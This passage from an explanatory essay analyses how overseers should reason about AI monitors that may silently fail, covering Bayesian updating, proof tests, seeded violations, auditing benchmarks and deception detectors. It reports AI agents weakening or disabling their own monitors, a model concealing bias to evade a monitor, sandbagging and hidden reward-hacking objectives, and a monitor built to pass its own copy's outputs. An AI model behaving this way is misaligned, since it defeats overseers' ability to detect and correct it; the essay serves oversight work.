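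These figures assume that the monitor is as likely to be dead in a week with a violation as in a harmless one. That is reasonable if the cause is a software bug, but less so if the agent can reach its own monitor, as could the two OpenAI agents that weakened an internal monitoring system. Suppose the monitor is dead in 20% of harmless weeks but in 50% of weeks with a violation, because the agent sometimes disables it first. The posterior is then 5.8%, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio drops to 2. The f that sets the ceiling is the chance that the monitor is dead when a violation happens, which may be higher than the average over all weeks.

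### Silence as evidence about the monitor

An empty list should also make the overseer slightly less confident that the monitor is working. The monitor had failed in 200 of the 928 silent weeks, so an empty list raises the chance of silent failure from 20% to 21.6%. The rise is small because a working monitor is also silent in 91% of weeks.

A silent monitor is more likely to be dead when the overseer expected trouble. With a 50% prior, the agent commits violations in 500 of the 1,000 weeks. Only 640 weeks are silent, 200 of them because the monitor is dead, so the chance that silence means a dead monitor rises to 31%. The more an overseer expected violations, the more a quiet week should make them doubt the monitor.

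In the extreme case, an overseer learns from another source that a violation took place. Of every 100 weeks with a violation, 28 are silent, and the monitor is dead in 20 of those 28, so the chance of silent failure rises to 71%. For the same reason, the neighbouring utility's call about a failed line should have made FirstEnergy's operators seriously doubt their alarm program. An overseer can also create such a situation on purpose with a proof test, which checks whether the instrument still responds.

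### A model of an instrument that may be unreliable

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) analyzes a general version of this problem, in which scientists use instruments that may not work. Its model has four variables, each either true or false. HYP is the hypothesis. CON is a test consequence, which is more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. REL is whether the instrument is reliable, and REP is whether it reports that the consequence holds. The model also needs five numbers, all of which the company's case supplies.

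| Symbol | Meaning | The company's case |
|---|---|---|
| h | Prior probability of the hypothesis | 0.9, that there was no violation |
| p | Chance that the consequence holds if the hypothesis is true | 1, since a harmless week always leaves a log that looks clean |
| q | Chance that the consequence holds if the hypothesis is false | 0.1, since a tenth of violations leave such a log too |
| r | Prior probability that the instrument is reliable | 0.8 |
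| a | Chance that an unreliable instrument gives a good report | 1, since a dead monitor is always silent |

Bovens and Hartmann make two simplifying assumptions about the instrument. If it is reliable, it always reports correctly whether the consequence holds. If it is unreliable, it gives a good report with the fixed chance a, whatever the truth, like a weighted coin. They also assume that whether the instrument is reliable has nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true, which is the assumption an agent breaks by disabling its own monitor. After one good report, the probability of the hypothesis is:

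h(pr + a(1 − r)) ÷ [(hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)]

With the company's values this is 0.9 ÷ 0.928, or 97.0%, which leaves the same 3.0% for a violation.

The model is useful because it makes the overseer specify how a broken monitor behaves. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) follows Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as a default for a, which makes a broken source equivalent to a fair coin toss. A monitor that broke in this way would raise alerts at random in half of all weeks. Silence would then lower the chance that the monitor is broken from 20% to 12%, and the chance of a violation to 2.2%. But some monitors fail by going silent. A working monitor would be silent in 91% of weeks, and if a broken one would be silent more often than that, silence makes a fault more likely.

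Whether repeating a reading helps also depends on how the monitor breaks. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second good report about the same consequence, from the same instrument, always raises confidence in the hypothesis. For the company, a second report means running the monitor again on the same log. If a broken monitor behaves like a coin, two silent runs lower the chance of a violation to 1.7%, and ten lower it to 1.1%, because a coin would hardly ever come up the same way ten times in a row. A monitor stuck on "safe" is the limiting case, in which a equals 1 and the chance of a violation stays at 3.0% however many silent runs there are.

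When each reading is about something new, such as another week's log, further good reports can lower confidence. Bovens and Hartmann show that this happens when the instrument is quite likely to be unreliable, an unreliable one usually gives good reports, and good reports would be fairly rare even if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a working monitor raises so many false alarms that it stays silent in only 40% of weeks with a trustworthy agent, and in 20% of weeks with an untrustworthy one. The overseer starts out 50% confident that the agent is trustworthy and sees a 20% chance that the monitor has failed and will always be silent. One quiet week raises confidence in the agent to 59%. After three in a row it is down to 55%, and after five to 51%, because by then the overseer should be nearly certain that the monitor has failed.

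A long silence from the company's monitor has a similar effect, even though the monitor is not prone to false alarms. Suppose the agent's true chance of a violation is 10% each week, independent of other weeks, and the monitor has been either working or broken the whole time.

| Quiet weeks in a row | Chance that the monitor is dead | Chance of a violation in the latest week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 3.0% |
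| 10 | 39% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 62% | 6.6% |
| 52 | 97% | 9.7% |

Over a year, a working monitor should have raised four or five alerts. The longer it goes without raising any, the more likely it is to be broken, and the closer the overseer's confidence should be to what it would be without a monitor.

The table holds the weekly 10% fixed, but a quiet year could also mean that the agent is safer than the overseer thought. A dead monitor and a perfectly behaved agent both produce an empty list every week, so more silence cannot help the overseer tell them apart. The ceiling therefore applies however many weeks pass, if the monitor may have been dead from the start. For example, if an overseer starts with a 10% probability that the agent is prone to violations at all, and a 20% chance that the monitor has silently failed, no run of quiet weeks can bring the probability that the agent is prone to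 violations below 2.2%.

Other philosophers have criticised how Bovens and Hartmann represent a faulty instrument. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomizers. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) describes his alternative as a fixed bias, which fits a monitor stuck on "safe" better than one that reports at random. It adds that in both versions an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. But many real faults are partial. A monitor might reliably catch leaked files but never notice a changed permission. An overseer can handle this by calculating separately for each kind of violation, with a different miss rate for each. Merdes and colleagues also discuss a rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be systematically wrong. An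 agent that suppresses alerts only when it misbehaves would make its monitor more like such a source.

### What a clean record supports

The calculations so far start from a prior, but developers often ask the overseer to draw a conclusion from a record alone, such as 300 tasks without a violation. Statisticians have a standard way to work out how strong a conclusion such a record supports.

Let x be the chance of a failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any x that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound is the x for which (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − x) ≈ −3. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

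Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when a report mentions no complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major blood-vessel injury. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series, so a short record without one can be compatible with an unacceptably high rate.

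Somebody would notice a limb lost in surgery, but a monitor detects only some failures, so its clean record bounds only the rate of failures it can detect. If it detects a share s of them, the bound on the true failure rate after n tasks is 3/n divided by s. With the company's 10% miss rate, s is 0.9, and the bound after 300 tasks is 1.1% instead of 1%. If the monitor detects only half of failures, the bound is 2%. Veterinary researchers have the same difficulty when they try to show that a group of animals is free of disease. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* revisits the calculation of how many animals to sample when the test can give false negatives.

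Under this rule, the company's overseer would need about 30 clean weeks to reach a 95% upper bound of 10% a week, or about 33 after correcting for misses. A working monitor would have to raise no alarms for well over half a year before its record alone could rule out rates above the overseer's prior.

If the share of violations the monitor catches is unknown and might be zero, a clean record puts no upper bound on the violation rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor failed before the first task and checked none of the 300. Then even an agent that committed a violation in every task would have a 20% chance of producing a clean record. The rule excludes only rates that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so it excludes nothing here. Multiplying the 80% chance that the monitor works by the 90% of violations it catches, to get a share of 72%, would be right if the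 monitor broke and recovered at random from one task to the next. There is an upper bound once the chance of silent failure is under 5%. At 1%, with the same miss rate, the bound is about 3.6/n for n tasks.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates so low that even a perfect instrument could not confirm them in time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a common requirement for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

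If software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and an observer starts with a particular prior that represents ignorance about that rate, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A record of 1,000 failure-free hours therefore supports an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched the software run for a billion hours without failing, which is more than 100,000 years.

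A stronger starting belief can make up for a shorter test, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from the belief. Littlewood and Strigini work through a case where a system is tested for 1,000 hours and the goal is an even chance that it will run for a million. In their examples, the observer has to put that chance at 46% or more before the test begins.

They also consider other evidence that could justify such a belief, such as a developer's record with a method that has always worked. By their formula, if a method has succeeded in n projects out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten straight successes leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project misses its target, which is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability less and less, because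 the most frequent faults show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the component that decides whether each result is correct, can be trusted. The same applies to AI agents. If a developer ran an agent through a million simulated tasks and saw no failures, the 3/n rule would suggest a failure rate of at most 3 in a million. But a monitor has to grade those tasks, and if there is a 5% chance that it was not working at any point, the million clean results give no bound on the failure rate.

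Littlewood and Strigini also say that how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available about it, and they correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. AI agents are a hard case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, observe that developers have to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour, because so little is known about how systems built by machine learning work inside. They judge that these methods deliver very low confidence. They also ask anyone who vouches for a system to say separately how safe it is and how sure they are. The 3/n rule gives the first answer, assuming the monitor worked, but the overseer still has to supply the second.

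### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the 10% prior or the 20% chance of silent failure. An overseer who chose other numbers could get a different posterior, so writing it as "3.0%" overstates its precision. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion".

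When few cases have been observed and none has gone wrong, the estimated risk depends heavily on what the analyst believed at the start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that are each supposed to express no opinion. After ten clean cases, their upper 95% limits ranged from almost zero to 24%. In another example, 167 patients had received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior built around the older agent's known rate of 0.15% gives an upper limit of 0.11%.

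The objection is valid for point values, and an overseer who reports "3.0%" without saying where the 20% came from deserves the criticism. But an overseer who refuses to name a number still has to decide whether to let the agent run on Monday, and that decision treats the risk as either low enough or too high. Littlewood and Strigini similarly reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation that ends in low confidence has served its purpose.

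The arithmetic is more useful for checking which conclusions still hold when the inputs change. The next table keeps the miss rate at 10% and shows the chance of a violation after a silent week.

| Chance of silent failure | Prior of 2% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 19.1% |
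| 100% | 2% | 10% | 30% |

If the overseer knows only that the prior probability of a violation is between 2% and 30% and the chance of silent failure is between 5% and 50%, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.3% to 19.1%. That range may be too wide to settle whether the agent should keep running, which also depends on how much harm a violation would do. The likelihood ratio varies less, from 1.8 to 6.9, and doesn't depend on the prior. Two overseers with very different priors can therefore agree that a quiet week should lower their odds of a violation by a factor of less than seven.

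Assuming the worst value for every input can make an overseer less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate gives her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The 3/n rule, which looks prudent, gives a higher false-positive rate and so lowers that chance to 1.8%. In the same way, an overseer who assumes a high false-alarm rate to be safe will dismiss real alerts. The cautious assumption is a high chance of silent failure when the list is empty, and a low false-alarm rate when there is an alert.

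A ceiling also helps an overseer who has no estimate of the chance of silent failure. Suppose a developer claims that a silent week lowers the chance of a violation to 1 in 1,000, and the overseer's prior is 10%. Raising the odds against a violation from 9:1 to 999:1 takes a likelihood ratio of 111. The monitor could therefore stay silent in at most 0.9% of the weeks with a violation, counting both ordinary misses and silent failures. A monitor that misses 10% of violations when it works cannot meet that standard even if it never breaks down. For a better monitor, the developer would need evidence that the chance of silent failure is below 1%, and empty lists cannot provide that evidence, however many there are.

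## Testing an instrument when the thing it measures cannot be seen

Showing that a monitor still works requires giving it something to detect. The overseer cannot confirm that Friday's empty list is correct, but can plant a fake violation in the agent's log and see whether an alert appears. Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown systems face the same difficulty, because years may pass without an emergency. They have worked out how to test these systems in the meantime and how much confidence the tests justify.

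### Faults that stay hidden until someone looks

A shutdown system in a chemical plant has a sensor, a logic unit that decides whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve that closes. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industry, set out good practice. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides failures by their effect. A safe failure may shut the plant down needlessly, which everyone notices, while a dangerous failure may stop the system from acting when it should. A dangerous failure that the equipment's own diagnostics do not reveal is called silent, and the chance that one is present grows with time since the last check.

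Diagnostics run automatically. *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, says they must also run frequently, and someone must decide in advance what happens when they find a fault. For an AI monitor, a small program could check every minute that the monitor is running and still receiving the log. This would catch a crash, but not bad judgments from a monitor that is running normally.

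A signal that stays on during normal operation makes some faults visible without any test. Many industrial sensors report their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero can only mean a cut wire or a dead sensor. If the scale started at zero, a cut wire on a tank's level sensor would look the same as an empty tank. Instrumentation Tools' *Sensors in Safety Control Systems*, a post on an engineering forum, recommends a related design in which the safety circuit carries current during normal operation and trips when the current stops. A broken wire then shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

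Like a scale that starts at zero, the company's list of alerts looks the same when the monitor has stopped working as when it has flagged nothing. The company could have the monitor add a line every hour with the number of actions it had checked and the number it had flagged, so that a missing line would reveal a failure. The monitor itself has to write this line after processing the actions, because a message from the server alone would keep arriving after the monitor had stalled. Even then, the line would show only that the channel works, since an instrument can be stuck and still display a plausible reading, as the gauge at Buncefield did.

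Engineers use proof tests for faults like that. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) describes how the tester manipulates the sensor to simulate abnormal conditions, checks whether the final element responds in the expected time, and confirms that the system takes the safe action when it loses a signal. The tester also records the equipment's condition before anyone repairs it, and whether it would have worked in a real emergency.

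A full proof test of the company's monitor would start with a harmless imitation of a violation in the agent's own working environment and end when a person opened the alert. Shorter tests leave out steps that can fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, estimated that about 10% of agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. A tester who pasted a fake violation into a finished transcript would not have discovered that gap. Later filters can also discard a transcript after the monitor has flagged it.

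### How often to test

Suppose that silent faults arise at a constant rate λ, and that every test reveals any fault, which the company then repairs at once. At time t after a passed test, the chance that the monitor has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore rises in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the time between tests. Its average is half the final value:

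average unavailability ≈ λT ÷ 2

A fault arises, on average, midway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval, which gives the same result. Green and Bell apply the formula to a system with 1.6 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. The system is out of action 0.7% of the time if it is tested every year and 7% of the time if it is tested every ten years.

If the company's monitor breaks at a rate of 10% a week and is tested every four weeks, the formula gives the 20% chance that it has failed silently, since 0.1 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. Weekly tests reduce that chance to 5% and the chance of a violation after a quiet week from 3.0% to 1.6%, although neither the agent nor the monitor's judgement has changed. Green and Bell use the approximation only when λT is below 0.1, and with tests every four weeks it is 0.4. The exact average is 17.6%, so the simple formula gives a cautious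 estimate.

An average also hides the effect of time since the last test. If the monitor is tested every four weeks, it is dead about 5% of the time in the first week after a test and about 30% in the fourth. The chance of a violation given an empty list rises from 1.6% in the first week to 3.9% in the fourth.

The overseer can do better by testing on Friday evening, after the quiet week and before the decision. If the monitor catches the planted violation, and if its faults last until someone repairs them, it was working all week and the chance of a violation is 1.1%. If it misses an obvious planted violation, the company can repair it and run it again on the saved log. Plant operators cannot rerun an emergency in which a shutdown valve stuck. But a Friday test would miss a fault that comes and goes, such as a crash on busy days after which the monitor restarts itself.

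The 10% failure rate needs evidence too. Green and Bell estimate rates by dividing the number of failures by the operating time. In their example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures in ten years, or about two per ten million hours. They consider this method adequate only after more than 10 failures. At a 10% failure rate, a company that tests one monitor weekly would find about five faults a year, so it would need more than two years of records.

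Unlike empty lists, a run of passed tests can provide evidence about silent failure. By the 3/n rule, n passes in a row put a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the chance that a fault arises between one test and the next. Halving that gives an upper bound of 1.5/n on the average unavailability. To show that average unavailability is below 1%, a developer therefore needs at least 150 passes, whatever the interval between tests. That takes almost three years with weekly tests, five months with daily tests and just over six days with hourly tests. However, six days may be too short if most faults come from rarer events, such as monthly software updates.

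### When the test reveals only half of the faults

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* lists what this requires: test conditions are identical to those in a real emergency, the test reveals every hidden fault and introduces no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. Real tests do not meet all these requirements. At Buncefield, testing could leave the backup switch disabled. HSE notes that some tests would destroy the component, such as a canister for suppressing explosions, and that others would expose workers to hazards. Similarly, an overseer of AI cannot have the agent send real customer data to a stranger to see whether an alert follows.

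If a test reveals a share c of the faults, the rest stay hidden until a more complete check. With L as the time between complete checks, the formula becomes:

average unavailability ≈ cλT ÷ 2 + (1 − c)λL ÷ 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a valve with made-up failure rates. A full test requires shutting down the plant, which happens every four years. With no other testing, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time on average. Moving the valve part of the way every three months would reveal some of its faults and reduce the figure to 1.5%. Even if operators moved it every hour, the figure could not fall below 1.4%, because only the full test every four years can reveal the remaining faults.

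Suppose the company's weekly test plants only a leaked file, and half of the monitor's faults affect other things, such as whether it receives records of changed permissions. Those faults arise at 5% a week, and the test never reveals them. After the monitor passes 14 tests in a row, there is an even chance that it has such a fault. The table pessimistically assumes that any fault stops the monitor from detecting whatever violation occurs.

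| Testing | Share of time the monitor is dead | Chance of a violation after a quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Complete test every four weeks | 20% | 3.0% |
| Complete test every week | 5% | 1.6% |
| Half of the faults every week, all of them every four weeks | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Half of the faults every week, all of them once a year | 65% | 7.1% |

Running the partial test every hour would improve the figure in the third row only from 2.3% to 2.1%. Planting a changed permission as well as a leaked file would help more than planting leaked files more often.

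### Planted violations and the monitor's judgement

A seeded case is a known problem planted among ordinary material. One blatant case is enough to show whether the monitor is working at all. The overseer needs many cases to measure the monitor's miss rate, and they have to resemble what the agent might really do. Even 100 seeded cases give only a rough figure. If the monitor misses 10 of them, its true miss rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

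Researchers obtain test cases with known answers in several ways. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take, then check whether their monitors flag them. METR had agents carry out a side task alongside their main one and counted how often a monitor failed to flag the run, a rate that varied with the pairing of agent and monitor. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested its detectors on a scripted agent whose behaviour was fixed in advance. AISI tested a monitor on real examples of cheating that its staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. Staff may also have missed the subtlest cases, and a monitor that matched their labels perfectly could miss the same ones.

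Seeded cases may be easier to catch than real violations, partly because the people who build them make the signs too plain. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, using synthetic agents that always showed both of the signs the detector looked for. The paper acknowledges that this made the agents easy to detect.

Planting a flaw can also leave traces that reveal it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in medical models and asked an AI auditor to find them by querying the models. Before the first run, the researchers noticed that the error messages from failed queries exposed the layer of software that added the flaw. If they had missed this, the auditor could have scored well without examining any medical predictions. Careless planting can also make a test unfairly hard. The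 researchers found and replaced one planted flaw that had almost no effect on the model.

Seeded cases also become less useful as tests once developers have used them to fix the monitor. An early version of the shadow-AI detector missed every agent whose provider used a shared delivery network. Its developers fixed the fault and stopped counting those agents as a fair test, since the detector's later success on them showed only that the fix worked. If a company adjusts its monitor after each missed seeded case, its measured miss rate will fall even if the monitor is no better at catching new kinds of violation.

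Finally, testers can plant only the violations they think of. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, deliberately built a monitor with a blind spot, described in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). The monitor judged nearly all material accurately, but always passed one narrow class of dangerous output if a copy of itself had written it. A tester who did not think to try that combination would have given the monitor an excellent score. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), from AISI, reports that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Some models also say they suspect they are being tested, which adds another difference between tests and real use.

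A higher miss rate on real violations than on seeded ones can cancel the benefit of frequent proof tests. If the company's monitor misses 10% of seeded violations but 30% of real ones, the chance of a violation after a quiet week is 3.6% even with weekly tests. Anthropic's automated check also did worse on real overreaching than on planted commands, though the gap was smaller and the real cases were few. Passing a test on easy seeded cases therefore shows only that a monitor misses few cases of that kind, although a monitor that fails such a test is almost certainly inadequate.

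### Auditors and models with a hidden flaw

Researchers can also test the auditors who look for flaws in a model. One team trains a model to have a secret flaw, and the auditors try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments from 2025. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting errors in how a task is scored), and three of four teams discovered it. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the same teams could not try again because they now knew the answer. In the other, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and found that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

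Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 flawed models for it to investigate, all from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They instilled each behaviour once by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and once by training on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its flaw. An attempt succeeded if another AI model judged any of the guesses to be right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

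The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text. The flawed model then continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant, and its continuations often revealed what it had learned to hide. Some tools made the agent less successful. Its success rate fell to 22.3% when it could alter a model's internal activations to push the model towards honesty, partly because models altered in this way often admitted to faults they did not have.

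More evidence did not always help. When the researchers gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the models only about a third as often as before. It had found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by conversation alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. For models that deferred to users' mistakes, however, the summaries raised its successes from 17 to 41. The researchers conclude that a tool can reveal useful evidence without making the auditor more successful, so judging what an audit is worth requires testing the auditor and the tools together.

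The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Suppose an overseer gives a new model a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw, and an auditor reports none. The chance falls to 4.5% if the auditor finds 58% of flaws, but only to 8.0% if it finds 22%. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a real flaw would arise.

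These calculations assume that the auditor never accuses a sound model. The benchmark cannot confirm this, because every model in it has a flaw and the agent always makes ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make the resulting flaws easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually. Allowing ten guesses makes the test more lenient too. The success rates are therefore probably higher than the same agent would achieve in a real audit, though a more capable agent might do better.

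### Testing a deception detector without confirmed deception

The company can plant a leaked file because everyone agrees on what one is, but it would be much harder to plant an agent that intends to deceive. A deception detector is a method, often a probe of a model's internal activations, meant to reveal when the model is trying to create a false belief to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that establishing how well such a detector works requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, which researchers lack.

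False or misleading output does not prove that a model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications more critically when applicants came from certain countries. This evaded a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may only have learned a habit of wording. A deception detector that did not flag the model would be wrong only if the model had planned the concealment.

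Many tests ask a model to play a part, which can make it hard to tell deception from fiction. In one, a system prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified material, and gives it the chance to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and its steady voice. The test would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, as an actor says false things without deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it very often answered that the author was an AI researcher.

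Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answers were honest.

Three possible workarounds each leave part of the problem unsolved. Detecting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, still requires knowing what it believes. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning cover only the deception it writes down, so researchers could not tell whether a detector was picking up deception or only deceptive-sounding text. Training a model to have a deceptive flaw, as in the auditing experiments, leaves it unclear whether the model deceives strategically or by reflex.

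FAR.AI argues for continuing anyway, because even an imperfect lie detector could be valuable. If a model can deceive its evaluators, its good behaviour in tests shows little about how it will behave later. Smith and colleagues also see value in detectors, and suggest improving the labels by changing one thing about the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical may be tracking the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model that misleads only people who could be fooled gives stronger evidence of intent than one that says the same thing to everyone. Such experiments take care and cannot settle every case, but they could yield a small set of examples good enough to expose a bad detector.

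### Thermometers without a true temperature

Scientists once had to judge thermometers without any confirmed temperatures to check them against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, explains the problem. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so scientists infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law relating height to temperature, but testing that law would require already knowing the temperature.

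Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even when makers marked 0 and 100 degrees at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and one filled with water read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to decide between liquids by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton and others disputed and nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

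In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer is to be trusted, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same conditions. He tested this by varying things that should not matter. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he chose them for high temperatures.

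The test works because a real quantity can have only one value in a given situation. If two instruments disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true value. Regnault's result was therefore strong evidence against mercury as a standard at high temperatures, but weaker evidence for air. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals, not that they were correct. His air thermometers would still have agreed if air expanded unevenly with heat in every one of them. His tests also stopped at about 340°C, according to NYU, so they could not show that air thermometers would keep agreeing at higher temperatures.

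An overseer can test a deception detector the same way. Researchers could train several copies of a probe on different halves of the data, or reword a conversation without changing its meaning, and compare the readings. If the copies give different readings for the same conversation, the overseer should not rely on any single one. Matching readings may still reflect a shared mistake. For example, copies trained on role-played lies might all respond to melodramatic language, and their readings would match as closely as those of copies that responded to deception.

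Agreement is also worthless if the instruments do not respond to anything, because monitors that are all stuck on the same reading agree perfectly. Regnault's thermometers agreed while their readings rose by hundreds of degrees, which showed that they were responding to something. A comparison of detectors likewise needs to include widely different situations, some in which deception would be useful and others in which it would be pointless.

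Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when they are of different types. Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C. Any of them could have been wrong, but they worked on different principles and so were unlikely to share the same error. Chang calls the way such standards improve "epistemic iteration". Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

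Researchers may be able to do the same for deception, but with two disadvantages. First, unlike mercury, a model might change its behaviour because someone is measuring it. Second, very different instruments could converge on temperature because it turned out to be a single quantity, and deception may not be. Smith and colleagues think there may sometimes be no definite fact about what a current model believes or intends. If so, good detectors could disagree because they measure different things, and refining them further would not make them agree.

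## Adding a second monitor and counting only what is independent

An overseer can add a second monitor to catch violations that the first one misses. Suppose a second model examines the same week's work and also misses 10% of violations. If the two err independently, both will miss the same violation 1% of the time, and the chance of a violation after silence from both is 0.1%, compared with 1.1% after silence from one working monitor. But multiplying 10% by 10% is right only if a violation that the first monitor misses is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

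### One alarm out of two, or two out of three

Anyone who installs several monitors must decide how many have to raise an alert before the agent stops. A one-out-of-two rule requires one alert, and a two-out-of-three rule requires two. The table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of violations and, unlike the company's monitor, wrongly flags 5% of harmless weeks. It also assumes that the monitors' errors are independent.

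| Alerts needed to stop the agent | Violations missed | Harmless weeks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor only | 10% | 5% |
| One out of two | 1% | 9.8% |
| Two out of two | 19% | 0.3% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

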